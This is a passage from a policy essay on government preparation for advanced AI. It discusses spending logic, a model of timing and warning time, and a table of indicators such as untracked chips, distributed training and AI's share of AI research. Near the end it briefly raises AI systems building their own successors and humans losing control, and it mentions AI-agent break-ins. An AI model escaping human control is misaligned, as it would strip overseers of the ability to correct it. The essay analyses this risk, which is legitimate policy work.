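Winter and Bullock admit that if AI progress levels off, their policies "would mostly be redundant". They still think governments should be willing to spend almost without limit, because even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth funding if the other 5% improves such an important transition. This reasoning holds for a modest programme. One that costs $1 billion a year for ten years and has a 5% chance of helping breaks even if the help is worth $200 billion, which is less than 1% of annual US economic output.

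But the same reasoning can't justify unlimited spending. It would support any number of measures at once, but officials have limited time and staff. It also depends on the measure having a 5% chance of helping, which nobody can check beforehand.

Some people think the risks already look small. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the 2023 letter calling for a pause, humanity has survived and American unemployment is only 4.3%. This is evidence against predictions that the models of 2023 would cause a disaster, but much weaker evidence about far more capable successors. The project also published the piece in early June, before most of the year's break-ins by AI agents became public.

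If the risks proved small, Winter and Bullock's measures would have cost taxpayers some money and created some paperwork for companies, but better security against theft would be useful anyway. Barnett's measures would have done more harm, because chipmakers would have lost sales, small buyers would have lost access to hardware, and other countries would have remained needlessly dependent on a few suppliers.

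The risk of misuse of power is harder to estimate. Winter and Bullock accept that they can't rule out that a government with more capacity to regulate would be quicker to do so. They left broader emergency powers off their list partly for this reason, citing the Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic. Two months after their essay appeared, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's models off the market on thin evidence. It did this with little of the expertise they recommend. This is only one case, but it suggests that denying a government expertise is a poor way to restrain it.

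### How the answer depends on timing

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people and organisations set the pace, governments have time to learn as they go. Several forecasts imply much less time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that within a year or two automation would expand the leading laboratories' effective workforces from thousands to hundreds of thousands. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that if the trend linking computing power to ability continued for only another year or two, the result would probably be "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In November Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not. Barnett and Scher expect AI smarter than the smartest humans soon, possibly in the 2020s or 2030s.

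These views are partly about different events. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how fast society changes, while the short forecasts are mostly about what AI will be able to do. A system could take over AI research well before most occupations had changed, so the danger that matters for limits could arrive early even if adoption is slow. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled favours the shorter forecasts, but it covers only one company and well-specified tasks.

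How much warning people get may matter more than the date. Suppose a control takes *m* years to build, the danger is *n* years away, and clear evidence appears *w* years before the danger does. A government that starts now succeeds if

*n* > *m*,

while one that waits for clear evidence succeeds only if

*w* > *m*.

If a control takes five years to put in place and the danger comes in 2047, a government that starts in 2027 finishes with 15 years to spare. One that waits for proof and gets it in 2044 finishes two years late, although it had 20 years to prepare. If the danger comes in 2029, neither government finishes in time, and only measures that take months would help, such as stronger security for model weights and outside evaluators inside AI companies.

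A distant date is therefore a good reason to wait only for those who also expect a long warning. Narayanan and Kapoor's view implies a long warning, because slow adoption would let people watch problems develop, while Barnett's view implies that there may be almost none. A distant date also makes hardware controls harder to rely on, since they would have to stay effective through two decades of algorithmic progress before they were most needed.

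### Signs to watch

Barnett names several trends that could end the chance to impose limits if they continue, including the spread of chips, advances in distributed training and the automation of AI research. The table combines these with signs from elsewhere in the debate.

| What to watch | The chance is growing if | The chance is shrinking if | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that governments can't locate | The total falls | The total rises, even if its share of all chips falls | Probably hundreds of thousands in China alone |
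| Training across scattered sites | It stays far behind training in one place | Scattered projects approach the frontier | Large companies and small groups keep publishing better methods |
| Dangerous abilities in open models | Defenders are ready before the models appear | Models appear before defences do | The best open model trails the frontier by about three months |
| AI's share of AI research | People still have to choose and check the work | AI completes whole rounds of research alone | 26% of the work at Anthropic, by its own estimate for August |
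| Outside access to AI companies | Law requires it at every frontier developer | Companies can refuse or withdraw it | Mostly voluntary |
| Relations between the United States and China | They exchange data-centre locations or test an inspection | Talks collapse or the two countries go to war | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, but no inspections |
| Essential services' reliance on AI | They can still operate when a model is withdrawn | Nobody remembers how to do the work without it | Varies widely, with few public tests |

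Some of these signs are easy to misread. Open models might fall further behind only because the frontier is moving faster, which would not make anyone safer. A government might find more missing chips because it has started searching properly, so officials should publish how hard they searched along with what they found.

The share of AI research done by AI probably deserves the most attention, because restrictions on human researchers lose much of their effect as that share rises. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors might also make people more likely to lose control of AI. But a change in the share a company reports means little unless an outside evaluator can see how the company calculated it.
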